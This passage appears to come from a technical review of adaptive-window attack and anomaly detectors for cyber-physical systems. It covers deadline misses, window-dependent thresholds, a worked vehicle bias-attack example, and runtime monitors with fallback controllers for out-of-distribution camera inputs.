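Across all 1,500 runs, the fixed window missed 1,132 deadlines and the adaptive window missed 96. However, the adaptive window produced excessive false alarms in 478 runs, compared with 224 for the fixed window. For aircraft pitch under a bias attack, the fixed window missed 96 deadlines and the adaptive window missed none, but the number of runs with excessive false alarms rose from 42 to 73 with the adaptive window.

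The adaptive window's effect on false alarms varies widely. For the motor under a replay attack, it met 46 more deadlines without increasing the number of runs with excessive false alarms. For vehicle turning under a bias attack, it met 34 more deadlines, but 66 more runs had excessive false alarms. These counts do not include the number of false alarms in each run.

The number of runs with excessive false alarms also varies with the type of attack. The adaptive window had excessive false alarms in 73 aircraft runs with a bias attack but in only three with a delay attack. This is puzzling, because alarms before an attack cannot depend on what kind of attack follows. The settings may have differed, or the count may include alarms just after a short attack ended, while the system was still recovering. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the difference.

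The adaptive window missed 76 deadlines for vehicle turning under a delay attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to some attacks having a negligible effect on the system, and give the motor's three misses as an example. Delayed readings are real readings from a moment earlier, so they are almost the same as current ones when the vehicle is moving steadily. The residuals then stay small, and no window size provides enough evidence to detect the attack.

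The comparison doesn't show that adapting the window is better than choosing a good fixed one. Zhang and colleagues don't give the length of the fixed window in these 15 cases. A shorter fixed window would probably also have missed fewer deadlines and raised more false alarms. To isolate the benefit of adaptation, a test would have to compare the adaptive window with several fixed lengths at the same false-alarm rate.

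### One threshold for every length

The detector compares the mean absolute residual in the window with the same threshold at every window length. Zhang and colleagues don't address adjusting the threshold, so that they can focus on timing. But the mean over a short window is noisier, so it crosses the threshold more often. The paper's formula makes this worse by summing *w* + 1 residuals and dividing by *w*. For a window of one, this doubles the average residual in normal operation.

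Tunga and colleagues show how the threshold should depend on window length when the system is linear and its noise is Gaussian. In normal operation, their sum of scaled, squared residuals from *p* sensors over *w* steps follows a chi-square distribution with *pw* degrees of freedom. The threshold β for a per-look false-alarm rate α is therefore the value for which

$$\Pr\left(\chi^2_{pw} > \beta\right) = \alpha.$$

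In the reactor example, if the window shrank but the per-step threshold stayed at the value set for a window of 50, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5 per cent to 28 per cent for a window of four and to 31 per cent for a window of one.

Setting the correct threshold for each window length would prevent this rise in false alarms, but short windows would then detect fewer changes. In the Gaussian model with δ = 1 and α = 0.001, a window of four changed samples has only a 14 per cent chance of raising an alarm. Increasing α to 0.05 raises this to 64 per cent. Accepting more false alarms near danger can therefore be sensible, but the designer should choose the false-alarm rate rather than let a fixed threshold determine it at each window length.

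### When the detector trusts a false reading

Zhang and colleagues argue that the window length limits the detection delay because readings that have left the window have passed the test, so any falsified readings must still be inside it. This is true only if the detector always raises an alarm before the first falsified reading leaves the window. If it doesn't, the method treats that reading as genuine and calculates the next deadline from it.

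The vehicle test shows how this could happen. The car was travelling at 4 m/s when the attack added 2.5 m/s to its measured speed. A controller that receives a reading of 6.5 m/s slows the car until the reading returns to 4 m/s. The true speed is then 1.5 m/s, below the safe minimum of 2 m/s.

The first false reading has a residual of 2.5 m/s. The next prediction starts from that false reading, so it already includes 84 per cent of the error, and the residual falls to

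$$2.5 \times (1 - 0.8435) = 0.39 \text{ m/s}.$$

The threshold on the mean residual is equivalent to 1.41 m/s. Without noise, a one-step window raises an alarm immediately, and a two-step window raises one at the second false reading, when the mean is 1.45 m/s. Longer windows never raise an alarm, so the false readings leave the window as trusted states. Once the measured speed is back at 4 m/s, the method calculates a deadline of four steps, although the car is already unsafe.

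In the actual test, the adaptive detector raised an alarm at the first step after the attack began, so its window must have been only one or two steps long, although the model without disturbance allows four at this speed. Zhang and colleagues do not give the allowance for disturbance for the vehicle, but it was probably large enough to shorten the deadline. A detector with a fixed window of 30 steps raised its alarm only after the car had reached an unsafe speed. It would never have raised one in the noise-free model, so the alarm probably came from noise or from behaviour that the model omits.

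The vehicle test is also weak evidence for adapting the window. According to the model, this car's deadline is at most four steps at any safe speed, so a window of 30 was always far too long. A fixed window of one step would have caught the attack just as early.

An attacker who knows the threshold can exploit this weakness by never exceeding the threshold. The detector of Tunga and colleagues checks only the total error in each window, so the attacker can even put all the permitted error into one reading per window. Akowuah and Kong avoid this case by assuming that the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

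The deadline is also a safe estimate only if the real system never departs from the linear model by more than ε per step. The five simulated systems are linear, so simulating them cannot test this condition, and the disturbance limit for the quadrotor is practically zero (1.56 × 10⁻¹⁵). For a road car, the weather that an OOD detector should recognise also changes the braking, so it may invalidate the model used to calculate the deadline.

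### What an OOD detector would need

A single search of preprints from January 2025 onwards returned five results, none of which describes an OOD detector that sets its window from a calculated safety deadline. Such a detector may well exist, since the search was so small. Among the results, Guo and Su minimise the detection delay for a required mean time to false alarm, and that requirement does not change as a vehicle approaches danger. Lin and colleagues predict safety violations over a fixed number of steps. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, lists the differing time horizons of autonomous systems among the open challenges and warns that more complex detectors are more likely to decide late.

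To adapt Zhang and colleagues' method, a designer would first need a valid threshold for every window length the detector might use. For camera scores, the designer would have to set each threshold from recorded in-distribution driving rather than from Tunga and colleagues' formula.

Choosing the window length at run time can raise the false-alarm rate. For example, glare on an ordinary road might raise the OOD scores and also make a parked car look closer than it is, so the system switches to a short window just when the scores are high. Dividing the false-alarm budget α among the possible lengths, as for parallel windows, keeps the overall rate within its limit. With 40 lengths and α = 0.001, this raises the threshold in the Gaussian model from z = 3.09 to 4.06.

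The detector also needs a state estimate that stays accurate when the camera's inputs change. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on clear mornings estimates the aircraft's position from camera images. When rain began after 20 seconds, its estimates deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 simulated runs. The paper's method assumes that some other measurement remains accurate, in this example the aircraft's speed, which comes from sensors other than the camera.

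A car could combine such a measurement with its last trusted camera estimate. If a stopped vehicle was 100 metres away one second ago and the wheel sensors show a constant 26.9 m/s, the vehicle is now about 73 metres away. This calculation fails if the other vehicle has moved, and it can't detect an obstacle that appeared after the rain began. A longer window makes the calculation less reliable because the last trusted estimate is older.

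An alarm is useful only if the system can still reach safety without the component that has failed. Sinha and colleagues define a recovery set, a group of states in which the system can remain safe without its camera network. For a delivery drone, this might be any state in which it has landed away from a road. At every step before an alarm, the controller plans both its normal route and a fallback route that leads to the recovery set using only the measurements that remain accurate. The controller takes the next step only if that step belongs to both plans.

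In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. The controller slowed the drone before the road and let it cross only after finding a route to a safe landing area on the far side. A simpler controller, which looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, had to land the drone on the road.

Sinha and colleagues also set the alarm threshold from recorded runs in which the network's error exceeded a chosen limit. They use only the first such moment in each run, which avoids correlated frames. To keep the probability of a missed failure at 1 per cent or below without raising an alarm at every step, they need at least 100 recorded failures. The guarantee also requires the test conditions to match those in the recordings, so it is weakest for weather missing from them. The method does not choose a window. The monitor has to raise an alarm by the first excessive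 error, so it cannot collect evidence afterwards.

*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a drone planner that allows time for a decision. A fast detector flags an unusual scene, and a slower language model then judges whether the drone needs to respond. The experimenters timed 500 answers from GPT-3.5-turbo to choose an upper limit on the wait. The planner keeps a recovery region within reach for that long, and the drone moves back towards the region while it waits for the language model's answer.

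This approach adapts the motion to the decision time, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues do. For OOD detection, the designer could choose a window long enough for the required statistical power, then limit the car's speed so that the window always fits within the time before the car must brake.
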